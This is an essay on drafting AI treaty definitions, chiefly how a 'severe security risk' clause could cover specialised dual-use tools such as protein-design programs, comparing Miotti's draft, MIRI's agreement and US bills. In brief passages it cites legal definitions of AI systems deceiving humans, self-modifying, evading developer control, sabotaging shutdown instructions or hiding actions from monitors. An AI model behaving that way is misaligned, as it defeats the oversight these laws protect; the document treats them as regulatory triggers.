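# Defining Dangerous AI by Security Risk: How a Treaty Could Cover Systems That Are Not General

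## The treaty clause on dangerous AI beyond general intelligence

Several proposed treaties on artificial intelligence (AI) would ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and artificial superintelligence, AI that surpasses them. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a draft "Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence", which also counts as dangerous any other AI system that poses "severe global or national security risks". This is a residual clause, which comes at the end of a list of definitions and covers whatever the named items miss.

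A treaty would include such a clause because a system can help cause a catastrophe in one field while being useless in every other. For example, a program that proposes protein sequences with a chosen function might let a competent team design a toxin that the team could not have designed alone. The same program cannot hold a conversation, plan a journey or write software, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. A treaty that bans only AGI and superintelligence would therefore leave it lawful, however many people the toxin could kill.

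### Terms

An AI model is the trained program. An AI system is the model together with the tools, safeguards and interface through which people use it. The difference matters in law because a company can put a model behind a website that blocks questions about nerve agents, while a thief who copies the model file gets the same abilities without that safeguard. A law might therefore count one system as dangerous and the other as safe, even though both use the same model. Legal texts often blur the two terms. A US Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 defines an AI system as "a particular model, program, or tool" within the field of AI. Miotti defines "artificial intelligence" in six overlapping ways but doesn't define a system or a model.

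General-purpose AI performs many different kinds of task, while a specialised system serves one field or task, such as designing proteins or analysing satellite images. The difference is range rather than strength, so a chess program that beats every living player is still specialised. Many of the specialised systems that worry governments are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and harmful or military uses. A protein-design program might produce a vaccine component or a toxin, and banning the program would prevent both uses.

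The last term, FLOP, is short for floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to train a model. Treaty drafters like counting them because they can write a number into the treaty before anyone knows what the finished model can do. The count has well-known weaknesses as a measure of danger, and it also takes some care to define. Miotti counts single-precision operations, which work on numbers 32 bits long. The definitions on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, from a version of a rival draft, use the 16-bit equivalent or the raw total, whichever is higher. Developers now do much of their training in 16-bit or shorter formats, so Miotti's definition, read literally, might not count those operations.

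### What the 2023 draft would ban

Miotti, the paper's only named author, is listed with the AI company Conjecture and offers the treaty text as a template for governments. The treaty has fourteen articles and borrows from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. It would enter into force after two ratifications.

Article I(4) treats AGI and human-level AI as the same thing, defining them as AI with "human-level performance at a wide variety of intellectual tasks" that is not confined to a narrow field. Article I(5) defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human-level performance "in most or all domains", potentially including planning, social skills, scientific research and AI development itself. Both definitions require breadth, so the protein program, which is designed for one field, would meet neither of them however much better it became at designing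 proteins.

Article I(7) states that "dangerous artificial intelligence systems" "includes collectively" human-level AI, AGI, superintelligence and "any artificial intelligence systems that pose severe global or national security risks". Every other definition in Article I uses "means" rather than "includes", so a state could argue that the list is open even beyond its open-ended last item. That item applies to "any" AI system that poses such risks, and one of Miotti's six definitions counts as AI every machine-based system that influences its environment by producing predictions, recommendations or decisions. A spam filter would therefore count as AI. Only the terms "severe" and "security risks" narrow the category, and Miotti defines neither.

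The preamble compares the risks of AI to those of nuclear war and uncontrolled pandemics, which suggests a high bar for "severe". It also recognises that global security risks can come from AI systems that nobody controls or from "human misuse". The mention of misuse is the better evidence that the treaty covers tools like the protein program, since such a tool does harm only when someone misuses it. Miotti's introduction also supports this reading, citing testimony to the US Senate in which Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said he expected systems that enable biological weapons within two or three years.

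Article II contains the treaty's main duties and shows how much the clause matters. Most of these duties depend on training compute. States would prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of any system above the "Moratorium Threshold", which starts at 10^24 FLOP (a trillion trillion operations). They would regulate systems between that threshold and a "Danger Threshold" a thousand times lower, at 10^21 FLOP. Developers of these regulated systems would have to show that they follow suitable safeguards. Miotti's examples are information security, probabilistic risk assessments, predictions of dangerous capabilities and outside audits.

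If the protein program were trained with 10^20 FLOP, an illustrative figure, it would be at a tenth of the lower threshold and neither compute rule would apply. Only Article II(4) could prohibit it. Under that article, states would ban the development and use, civilian or military, of human-level AI, AGI, superintelligence "or other forms of highly dangerous artificial intelligence systems".

The treaty regulates general-purpose models above one training-run size and prohibits them above a larger one, but it has no regulated tier for small specialised systems. Their developers have no obligations unless a system counts as "highly dangerous", in which case every use is unlawful, including the search for vaccines. This arrangement is especially bad for dual-use tools, because licensing, secure storage and user screening would let the good uses continue. A drafter who keeps the residual clause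 should probably add a regulated tier to it.

A second difficulty is a drafting fault. Miotti defines "dangerous artificial intelligence systems", but the operative articles use "highly dangerous", which the text never defines. The defined term appears again only in Article III(2), where the parties recognise that such systems will need less computing power as algorithms improve. That sentence imposes no duty connected with the definition. Read literally, then, the treaty contains no prohibition that depends on the definition or its phrase "severe global or national security risks".

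The two expressions could plausibly be synonyms, and the mismatch a result of haste, because the treaty's vocabulary is inconsistent throughout. Article IV requires emergency plans to halt "dangerous artificial intelligence development" and to stop the spread of a "dangerous artificial intelligence model", while Article VIII adds reports of "dangerous capabilities". But a state that wants to keep its specialised systems has at least two counterarguments. It could argue that "highly" must add something, so a system may pose severe security risks without being highly dangerous. It could also argue that "other forms of", coming straight after AGI and superintelligence, refers to things of the same broad kind, in which case no specialised system falls within Article II(4). Miotti's own summary of Article II lends this second argument some support, since it mentions a ban on human-level AI, AGI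 and superintelligence but leaves out the rest. However, the summary is not the treaty text, and the customary rules for interpreting treaties would have to settle the matter.

Above the Moratorium Threshold, states would have to prohibit development, use, deployment, transfer and possession. Even on its widest reading, Article II(4) covers only development and use. A government could keep the protein program on a server or give a copy to an ally without violating the article's wording. The omission of transfer matters most because the program is a small file that anyone can copy.

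Article II(5) would require each state to report to the United Nations Security Council any individual or group it suspects of developing or using "highly dangerous" systems, or of attempting to. The Council can impose sanctions and authorise force. Suspicion is a low threshold, and the treaty does not define "highly dangerous". One government might report a university laboratory that works on viral proteins while another reports nobody, and both could claim to have followed the treaty. It is also unclear whether a state would ever have to report its own military programme, since the duty concerns an "individual or group".

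Article XI makes the scope less clear. It lets each state regulate by criteria other than FLOP, including the field in which a system works and the presence of "certain dangerous capabilities". Specialised systems call for these criteria, but the draft leaves them to national law. Article XI(3) then makes every state responsible for regulating developers whose activities "could pose national or global security threats". Systems that pose severe security risks are therefore to be prohibited, if Article II(4) reaches them, while activities that could pose security threats are to be regulated, and the draft does not define the boundary between the two. Miotti may have meant Article XI to cover most specialised systems and Article II(4) to cover only extreme cases. That would be sensible, but the treaty would need to state it explicitly.

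### A draft aimed only at superintelligence

A residual clause is optional, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, left it out of the draft agreement that its Technical Governance Team published in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explains the draft. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Developers would need no permission for runs below 10^22.

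In the version on the book's website, superintelligence is any AI whose cognitive performance is so far above the human level that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". "Dangerous AI activities" are those, including early steps, that substantially increase the risk of someone creating superintelligence. The definitions have no catch-all clause for other dangers, so a tool for designing toxins is covered only if it also brings superintelligence closer.

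This wording is also vague, because judging whether an activity "substantially" raises the chance of superintelligence requires a forecast, and experts disagree about such forecasts. But the drafters keep the forecast out of daily enforcement in two ways. They define the phrase through specific limits in later articles, and the treaty's agency may modify those limits. They also have the parties presume that anyone who develops AI beyond the limits without authorisation is aiming for superintelligence. An inspector then has to establish what the developer did, without predicting what the resulting system might do. Miotti's residual clause has no comparable provisions.

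The protein program, at 10^20 FLOP, would not need approval. Scher and colleagues want the halt to preserve "current, safe AI applications", and they aim to restrict only research that advances toward superintelligence or would undermine verification. Specialised work remains possible largely because the treaty restricts AI systems by scale and research by its aims. A small specialised system therefore has the same freedom whether it is dangerous or harmless.

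Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Under MIRI's draft, people could keep using it because the prohibition applies to new training. But Miotti's Article II(1) covers possession and use, so every copy would be illegal, whether or not anyone had shown the model to be dangerous.

Anyone defending a residual clause has to answer Scher and colleagues' argument for a narrow scope. They write that bans are usually a poor way to handle dangerous technologies, and that superintelligence is an exception because it could end the human species. They list new biological weapons and large cyberattacks among the risks of AI, but think humanity could probably survive them. If they are right, a ban designed to prevent extinction may be the wrong way to control an AI tool that designs toxins.

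Still, survival of the species is a very low standard for a security treaty. Governments ban chemical weapons even though they have never threatened to kill everyone. Scher and colleagues add that their halt would reduce the misuse of powerful AI as a side effect, which seems right for large general-purpose models. But the halt would do nothing about a system a hundred times below the monitored threshold. The argument supports separate rules for specialised systems, possibly short of a ban, but it does not show that such systems need no rules.

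### A security effect inside the definition of superintelligence

A bill now before the US Congress takes a different approach. It is a domestic bill, but it would also direct the US government to seek international agreements, so its definition could well end up in a treaty. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced it on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it on 23 September. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) links to the bill text and a section-by-section summary. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that the proposal did not yet have a bill number on the day of its release. The Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial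 superintelligence* (2026), says it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

According to Stan, the bill defines superintelligence as a system that either exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A system could therefore count as superintelligent because of the threat it poses to people's security, even if it is not better than humans at most things. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill instead requires AI to show, or be easily modifiable to show, "all of the characteristics" on its list.

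The description of the bill narrowed in three weeks. The summary that Sanders's office released with the first announcement, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, which includes AGI. It also described disempowerment as "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". The press release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only systems that exceed human performance across most domains, and it drops "undermining" but keeps "overthrowing". The deletion was wise because someone could accuse a mediocre propaganda tool of undermining a government, and the bill carries prison terms of up to 20 years. The remaining wording is still odd, since it treats the fall of one government as a way of disempowering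 humanity.

None of this covers the protein program, which neither plans nor executes anything, but the bill has a provision that might. Roll Call reports a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. The first of these describes a dangerous specialised system fairly well, even though a toxin-design tool is not a precursor of superintelligence. Accounts of the legal effect differ. In the press release, Casar describes an immediate halt to such capabilities, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for the new federal department to watch. The bill's separate pause on advanced AI starts at 10^25 operations, ten times the upper threshold in the other two texts, and would cover neither the protein program nor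 DeepSeek-R1.

Miotti's wording, "severe security risk", covers dangers that a list of named capabilities would miss because nobody thought to include them, but it is harder to test for than a named capability such as weapons uplift.

### What a drafter has to settle

Anyone who wants to keep or judge a clause like Article I(7) must first ask which states would read the vague version narrowly if they signed it, which would read it broadly, and whether the law of treaties would reconcile their readings. If the answer is unsatisfactory, "severe" needs a more precise definition. That could be a number of deaths, a sum of money or a comparison with known disasters, along with how likely the harm must be and how much of it the system must add beyond what people could already cause.

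The phrase "global or national" needs the same treatment. A system that strengthens one state's defences may threaten its neighbour, and a clause that protects every nation's security as that nation judges it could ban much of the world's military software. Either each state for itself or a common body has to decide such cases. The drafter must also choose a test for identifying the systems, which could be based on training compute, measured capabilities, field of use or some mixture of these.

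The choices then have to be tested against actual systems. Biological models are the obvious test, because the same model can serve medicine and weapons design. Chemistry tools, cyber systems and military AI pose other problems for the wording. It makes sense to settle the form of the category only after this testing, with a named authority to apply it, a list that the parties can amend, and a procedure for systems that nobody foresaw at signing.

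## What vague scope does to a treaty

Governments that disagree about a treaty's wording argue under the rules of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The United States has never ratified it, but the International Court of Justice treats its rules on interpretation as customary law, which binds states whether they joined or not. Pellet's *Canons of Interpretation under the Vienna Convention* observes that most cases before international courts involve treaty interpretation, and quotes Lord McNair's remark that writers on treaty law approach no part of the subject with more trepidation than interpretation.

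### Reading the residual clause under the Vienna Convention

Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires an interpreter to read a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The interpreter also takes account of what the parties later agreed or consistently did, and of other international law that binds them. Under Article 32, the interpreter may then consult the preparatory work (drafts and negotiating records) and the circumstances in which the states concluded the treaty. This material can confirm a reading, but it can determine the meaning only where Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result.

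Suppose two states have ratified Miotti's treaty and agree that "highly dangerous" in Article II(4) refers to the definition in Article I(7). One wants to ban the protein-design program and reads the residual clause broadly, as covering anything a government regards as a severe security risk. The other reads it narrowly, as covering only systems comparable to AGI.

The ordinary meaning of the words favours the broad reading. In everyday English, an unpatched mail server and an employee with gambling debts are both security risks. "Severe" excludes trivial cases but sets no minimum size, and nothing in the phrase requires a system to be good at many things. Under Article 31(4) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that claimed a narrower, technical meaning would have to prove that the parties intended it.

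"Includes" and "any" can also widen the definition. If "includes" leaves the list open, even a system outside every listed item may count as dangerous. But Miotti wrote "includes collectively", which may only mean that one label covers all the items together. "Any" removes exemptions by type, so military, small and specialised systems are all still AI systems. But the system must still pose a severe risk, which "any" does not define.

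Context supports the narrow reading more. The "same broad kind" argument about Article II(4), which lawyers call *ejusdem generis*, also applies to the residual clause, since the items named before it are all general systems. Article XI, which deals with regulation by field and by dangerous capability, is headed "National regulations beyond the scope of the treaty", so a narrow reader can argue that the parties knew about specialised systems and left them to national law.

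Someone who reads the last item broadly can respond with another common principle, that an interpreter should avoid readings that leave words without effect. The terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" already cover systems that match or exceed human performance across many fields. If the last item means only systems like those, it adds very little, perhaps a versatile system that falls just short of human performance.

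The treaty's object and purpose come mainly from its preamble, which both sides can quote. In it, the parties express concern about consequences "visited upon all humankind" by a disaster from advanced AI, which suggests that a toxin able to kill a few thousand people is outside the treaty's concern. But the last recital lists "other forms of highly dangerous artificial intelligence" alongside human-level AI and superintelligence as something to prevent. The preamble refers repeatedly to global or international security and never to national security. A narrow reader can therefore argue that "national" in Article I(7) is a mistake that should be corrected in light of the treaty's purpose, while a broad reader can argue that the parties chose to go further than their preamble.

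States could settle the treaty's scope by how they act after signing, but only if they act alike. Under Article 31(3), later practice counts where it establishes the parties' agreement about the meaning. If every party banned protein-design programs and nobody protested, the broad reading would prevail. A ban by only half of them would show only that the parties disagreed. The parties could also adopt an agreed interpretation at the yearly conferences that Article X of Miotti's draft provides for. That would be the easiest fix, although it needs the consent of the state that benefits from the narrow reading.

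Preparatory work would help interpret the treaty only if governments had actually negotiated it. Miotti's summary, which leaves the residual clause out of Article II, would carry some weight if governments had used the paper as their working draft. If delegates had proposed adding "including specialised systems" and then dropped the phrase, lawyers arguing for a narrow reading would rely heavily on that deletion.

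Translation complicates the scope, because Article XIV makes six language versions equally authentic. Under Article 33 of the Vienna Convention, a term is presumed to mean the same in each version, and where the versions do differ, the meaning that best reconciles them prevails. English separates "safety" from "security", but Spanish *seguridad*, Russian *bezopasnost* and Chinese *anquan* cover both. In those versions, a global security risk might include accidents that an English reader would call a safety problem, such as those caused by faulty medical software used worldwide.

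A tribunal could probably defend either reading, but I think it would be more likely to choose one in between, which covers specialised systems only if they could cause mass deaths. However, Article XII provides no tribunal. States that disagree must consult each other and seek a settlement by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, so no state could force another into court.

### Vagueness, ambiguity and breadth

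*Article 31 General rule of interpretation*, a chapter of commentary on the rule, says at the outset that no human drafter can remove all doubt about a text's scope. A drafter can at least identify which defect a phrase has, which matters because "vague" is used for several defects that need different repairs.

A term is vague when it has borderline cases, as "severe" does. A program that could help someone make a pathogen that kills a million people poses a severe risk, and one that might help someone cause a few cases of food poisoning does not, but the meaning of the word doesn't settle the cases in between. A treaty can reduce this vagueness by giving a numerical threshold or a set of worked examples.

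A term is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct meanings, each of which may be exact. For example, a ban on models "trained with more than 10^24 FLOP" is ambiguous when a developer buys a model that took 9 × 10^23 FLOP to train and trains it for a further 2 × 10^23. The model is well below the limit if only the new training counts, but above it, at 1.1 × 10^24, if the two amounts are added. Drafters can fix this by choosing one meaning and writing it down. Scher and colleagues deal with part of this problem in the MIRI draft, which sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of models that already existed when the agreement took effect.

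A broad term can still be clear. "Any AI system that processes genetic sequences" has few borderline cases, but it covers hospital software that looks for inherited diseases as well as tools for redesigning viruses. Exceptions would help here, but a sharper definition of "genetic sequence" would not.

The residual clause has all of these defects. "Severe" is vague, "national" could mean one's own nation or any nation, and "any artificial intelligence systems" is extremely broad under Miotti's definition of AI.

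### What the vagueness costs

Vague scope would first cause trouble in national parliaments, because Article II obliges each party to prohibit certain systems, and states carry out a duty like that through their own statutes. One parliament might list biological design tools, another might copy the treaty's phrase, and a third might ban only AGI. All three states would report that they had complied. The developers of the protein program could then move to the country with the narrowest law and offer downloads to people everywhere. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention bars a state from using its own law to justify breaking a treaty, but that rule is of little use until somebody establishes that the treaty required a wider law.

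A parliament that copied the phrase into a law carrying prison sentences would have a different problem, because legal systems widely hold that a crime must be clearly defined in advance. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) describes two versions of the broader principle that laws must be clear. The US Supreme Court held in 1926 that a statute violates due process if people of ordinary intelligence have to guess at its meaning, and the EU's Court of Justice requires rules that let people know precisely what their obligations are.

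A researcher on trial for building the protein program would argue that nobody could have known beforehand that it posed a severe security risk, and might well win. The state could avoid this by writing a narrower offence, but then national laws would diverge again. If a court struck the statute down, Article 27 would still prevent the state from using that as an excuse for breaching the treaty.

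Even a developer who wanted to obey might not be able to find out how. Whether a system poses a severe risk depends on things the developer doesn't control, such as who obtains a copy, which laboratories will make the proteins it designs, and what other tools are already public. If someone else published a laboratory protocol, a program that had been harmless could become dangerous, and its developer would be in breach without having changed anything. Cautious companies and universities would presumably leave the field to people who worry less about prosecution.

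Each government knows its own programme in detail but sees its rival's only from outside, and each gains by calling the rival's dangerous and its own defensive. Without an agreed measure, neither description is clearly false. The duty to report suspects to the Security Council would give such accusations a formal channel, but the five permanent members can veto action against themselves or their allies. Accusations would therefore be easy to make and often lead nowhere, and after enough of them other states might stop taking even the true ones seriously.

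Inspectors need something to measure, and no instrument measures the severity of a risk. Scher and colleagues based their limits on computing operations because these are relatively easy to define and measure. Inspectors can compare chips, electricity use and logs with a declared figure. Under Article V, states would declare the amount and location of large concentrations of advanced chips, and inspectors would check that nobody was using them to exceed the Moratorium Threshold. These declarations and checks would not help an inspector who found the protein program on a laptop.

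Nuclear disarmament has a similar difficulty. Glaser (2017) warns in *Ceci N'est Pas une Bombe* that existing definitions of a nuclear weapon are vague or ambiguous, which may cause problems for any future treaty that requires inspectors to authenticate warheads, track them and verify that states dismantle them.

### Bans that apply only after the harm

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2025, criticises proposals that define the banned thing as whatever could lead to human extinction. Its author, a lawyer, argues that a ban defined by outcome cannot apply until the damage is done, and that extinction would leave nobody to enforce it.

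The author wants the law to apply when earlier conditions are met, as it does in other fields. Under EU data protection law, regulators can fine a company for inadequate security measures whether or not there has been an intentional breach. Under US export-control law, supplying restricted software without a licence is an offence, whatever the supplier intended. For AI, the author suggests thresholds for capabilities such as autonomous replication or systematic deception, but only as examples.

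Miotti's wording partly avoids this criticism. Article I(7) covers systems that "pose" risks, so a government could act before any harm occurs. But it would lack proof, because the most convincing evidence that a system is dangerous is an attack in which somebody used it. If the government waits for an attack, the clause works as an outcome-based ban after all. Otherwise, it must rely on a forecast that another government's experts can dispute. The parties could agree in advance on what evidence is enough, but then that evidence, perhaps a test result, would in practice define which systems the treaty covers.

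Most of the exact limits that the post attributes to nuclear treaties come from outside them. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses the figures of 8 kg of plutonium and 25 kg of highly enriched uranium to plan inspections, and the threshold for delivery systems, 500 kg carried over 300 km, belongs to an informal export-control arrangement. The zero-yield limit is governments' interpretation of the test-ban treaty, which prohibits "any" nuclear explosion without defining one. This history supports a milder conclusion than the post's: a treaty can start with a general term if a competent body later supplies the numbers.

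### The case for loose wording

Legal theorists distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a limit of 10^24 FLOP, specifies in advance what people must do. With a standard, such as a ban on severe security risks, a judge or official decides afterwards what people were required to do.

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) argues that rules usually cost more to create than standards, because lawmakers have to investigate beforehand. Standards usually cost more to use, because people must work out what a standard requires before they act, and an adjudicator must do so again when judging their actions. People are also more likely to act as the law intends when they can cheaply find out what it requires, which favours rules.

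Suppose a rule costs *D* more to draft than a standard and saves each of *n* developers *s* in legal advice and testing. The rule is cheaper overall if *n* × *s* is greater than *D*. For illustration, if a rule for protein-design programs took an extra $20 million of expert work and saved each developer $50,000, it would break even at 400 developers. For a kind of system that nobody has built, *n* is zero and may stay zero, while *D* is enormous because the experts have nothing to examine. A standard is then cheaper, which seems to me the best argument for having a residual clause. The calculation leaves out the harm from wrong decisions, which could far exceed the legal fees.

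Kaplow also distinguishes when a law gets its content from how detailed that content is. A rule can be long and full of exceptions, so a drafter who dislikes crude thresholds doesn't have to settle for a standard.

The meaning of a general term can also change without an amendment. In 2009 the International Court of Justice held that the word for commerce in an 1858 treaty between Costa Rica and Nicaragua could cover carrying tourists. The Court presumed that parties who use a generic term in a treaty of unlimited duration expect its meaning to develop. The meaning of "security risk" could expand in the same way to cover a kind of AI that nobody imagined at signing.

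With a precise rule, meanwhile, people know exactly what to avoid. The US assault weapons ban of 1994 identified many rifles by features such as bayonet mounts and flash suppressors, and manufacturers soon sold very similar rifles without them. A laboratory facing a limit of 10^24 FLOP could stop at 9.9 × 10^23 and look for improvements that don't need more computing. Scher and colleagues allow for this to some extent by setting their limit slightly below the training compute of models near the state of the art in August 2025, partly as a buffer against better algorithms. As a result, the limit probably prohibits some training runs that would be harmless with today's methods.

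The lawyer's post on LessWrong also contains evidence for this side. It compares a weak AI ban with tax law, where multinationals stay just inside the legal line and, by the post's rough estimate, get away with 80% of what the law was meant to prevent. But tax codes are among the most detailed laws, and companies exploit their exact wording. Exact thresholds for AI would give companies a similar opportunity.

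Loose wording also has a diplomatic use. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, set out the advantages of precise, binding obligations backed by third parties, but emphasise that states and other actors often prefer softer arrangements, including less precise ones. Two governments that can't agree on a list of banned military systems might both sign a ban on "severe" risks, start exchanging information, and fill in the details once they trusted each other more. If they insisted on the list first, the treaty would regulate nothing during the negotiations, which might still be going on ten years later, as they were for autonomous weapons.

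These benefits all depend on somebody having the authority to fill in the details. In *The Concept of Legalization*, Abbott, Keohane and colleagues describe international arrangements by three characteristics. Obligation is how far the rules legally bind states. Precision is how unambiguously the rules define the conduct they require, authorise or forbid. Delegation is how much authority third parties have over the rules. An imprecise treaty can still work if it delegates enough, because a court or agency supplies what the drafters left out.

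Miotti's residual clause combines a firm obligation with very little precision and hardly any delegation. Under Article VI, states promise to negotiate about creating an agency. The agency would verify compliance, do research and adjust the compute thresholds, but the article does not give it the job of deciding which systems pose severe risks. Kaplow's standards get their content when an adjudicator applies them to a case, so without an adjudicator this one might never get any. Adding a court would not fully solve the problem because, as Schuett points out, judges would then have to develop a definition that meets the same requirements.

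### The nuclear precedent

Defenders of loose wording have one very good example in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. It "famously avoided defining" a nuclear weapon, as Glaser puts it, and nearly every state has joined. The 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright doesn't define them either, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The prohibition on developing, producing, manufacturing, or otherwise acquiring nuclear weapons*.

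The NPT had advantages that the AI clause lacks. Governments in 1968 knew what a nuclear warhead was, and doubts arose mainly over unusual cases such as warheads with removable nuclear parts. The treaty does define "nuclear-weapon State", a term it could not leave in doubt, as a state that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Inspectors also work largely with nuclear material, which they can weigh. A treaty on specialised AI systems that pose severe security risks would begin without an agreed example, a cut-off date or a material that inspectors could weigh.

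Even with these advantages, the NPT has caused contentious debate since 1970. Jonas and Braunstein (2018), in *What's Intent Got to Do With It?*, attribute much of that debate to the treaty's many ambiguous provisions. They focus on the phrase "peaceful purpose" in Article IV, which raises a problem much like that of dual-use AI, because an enrichment plant can produce reactor fuel or weapons material.

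The Nautilus Institute's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty’s Gordian Knot* (2026) deals with another dispute, over US nuclear bombs in Europe. Article I of the NPT forbids nuclear-weapon states to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. Yet the United States keeps bombs in allied countries whose own pilots train to deliver them, and lawyers still disagree about whether this is legal. The NPT has survived such disputes, so vagueness evidently doesn't always destroy a treaty. But they suggest that an AI clause won't become clearer with time alone if powerful parties benefit from the doubt.

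In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union banned all intermediate-range missiles, both nuclear and conventional. The Arms Control Association's *Toward Verifiable Definitions of a Nuclear Weapon* recounts that this broad ban avoided possible ambiguity. If the treaty had banned only nuclear missiles, inspectors would have had to tell them from conventional ones. The negotiators accepted a category wider than the nuclear threat because it was easier to check.

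The equivalent for AI might be a ban on every protein-design program above a certain size, dangerous or not. Such a ban would deprive patients of new medicines, whereas the missile treaty only made its parties give up some conventional weapons. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds a similar tension in choosing conditions for relaxing a limit on AI, because conditions that are unambiguously met or unmet generally reflect the true level of risk less accurately.

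### A yardstick for definitions

Schuett proposes requirements for legal definitions, drawn from EU and US law and from good legislative practice. Five of them appear below, with Schuett's "flexibility" renamed "adaptability". A sixth, that people without expert knowledge should understand the definition, matters less in a treaty that ministries and inspectors apply, and a drafter can consider it together with precision. The table rates the residual clause on the five requirements and, for comparison, MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, assuming that the aim is to control dangerous specialised systems. MIRI had a different aim, so the limit's poor marks on coverage are not a criticism of MIRI's work.

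| Requirement | What a good definition does | Residual clause | Limit of 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding over-inclusion | Leaves out systems that need no regulation | Fails on the broad reading | Fails in part, since it covers large models whatever they can do |
| Avoiding under-inclusion | Covers every system that needs regulation | Fails on the narrow reading | Fails, since it misses small specialised systems |
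| Precision | Gives a clear answer for each system | Fails | Passes, once the parties agree how to count |
| Practicability | Gives that answer with little effort, from information people usually have | Fails, because it needs a forecast of harm | Passes for large data centres |
| Adaptability | Accommodates technical progress | Passes | Passes only if somebody keeps revising the number |

Schuett considered only EU and US law and warns that other jurisdictions may add requirements or weigh these differently, so the list is most useful as a checklist for comparing drafts. Schuett finds existing definitions of AI highly over-inclusive and vague, and doubts that any definition of the term could meet every requirement.

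Schuett advises lawmakers to decide which risk they want to reduce and define the law's scope by the main causes of that risk, instead of defining AI. Those causes could be how developers build a system, what people use it for, or what it can do. Llerena (2023), in *Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence*, similarly argues for a global regime with tiers of risk, so that minor applications escape needless intrusion and the scope is clear to those it regulates. The residual clause resembles this approach but is incomplete, because it names a risk without identifying any causes.

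The clause also leaves open how much harm the parties want to prevent, and to whom. Until they agree on this, nobody can properly apply the tests for over-inclusion and under-inclusion, because Schuett measures both against the objective of the regulation.

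## Setting how severe the harm must be

Miotti's residual clause covers systems that "pose severe" risks. To make that phrase usable, a drafter must specify what kind of harm counts, how large and how likely it must be, how much the system must contribute to it, and whether to measure the risk with the system's safeguards on or off. Most existing laws give a number for the size of the harm but leave the rest vague, which is a poor basis for a ban. Two governments could agree that 50 deaths are severe and still disagree about the protein-design program, because one counts every imaginable attack and the other counts only the attacks it expects.

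### Existing severity lines

The most copied threshold comes from *California SB 53* (2025). In AGORA's copy, the law applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that such a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

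Governor Kathy Hochul of New York then proposed rewriting her state's bill with nearly the same text, as Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two laws now share one definition of catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in Congress in July 2026, uses the same figures, and so does OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. The four texts probably reflect a single judgement that 50 is the right number, which three of them borrowed. California's legislators had considered a higher number. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a version with a threshold of more than 100 people, while the committee's later analysis gives more than 50, with the billion dollars unchanged.

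The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, sets a lower threshold. Its "covered incidents" include unintended conduct by an AI system that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. They also include events that harm nobody, such as a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down or hiding its actions from a monitor.

The EU's AI Act doesn't set a numerical threshold for how severe the harm must be. Carey (2025) explains in *Regulating Uncertainty* that "systemic risk", a category that applies only to general-purpose models, refers to risks from a model's "high-impact capabilities" that may have widespread consequences across the EU's internal market. These consequences can come from the model's broad influence or from harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large. Capabilities are high-impact if they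 "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Because this test compares models with each other, on this test alone a model could drop out of the category when its rivals improved, even if it was as dangerous as before.

| Text | Severity line | What crossing the line triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or over $1 billion in property damage | Published safety plans, risk assessments and incident reports | Enacted September 2025 |
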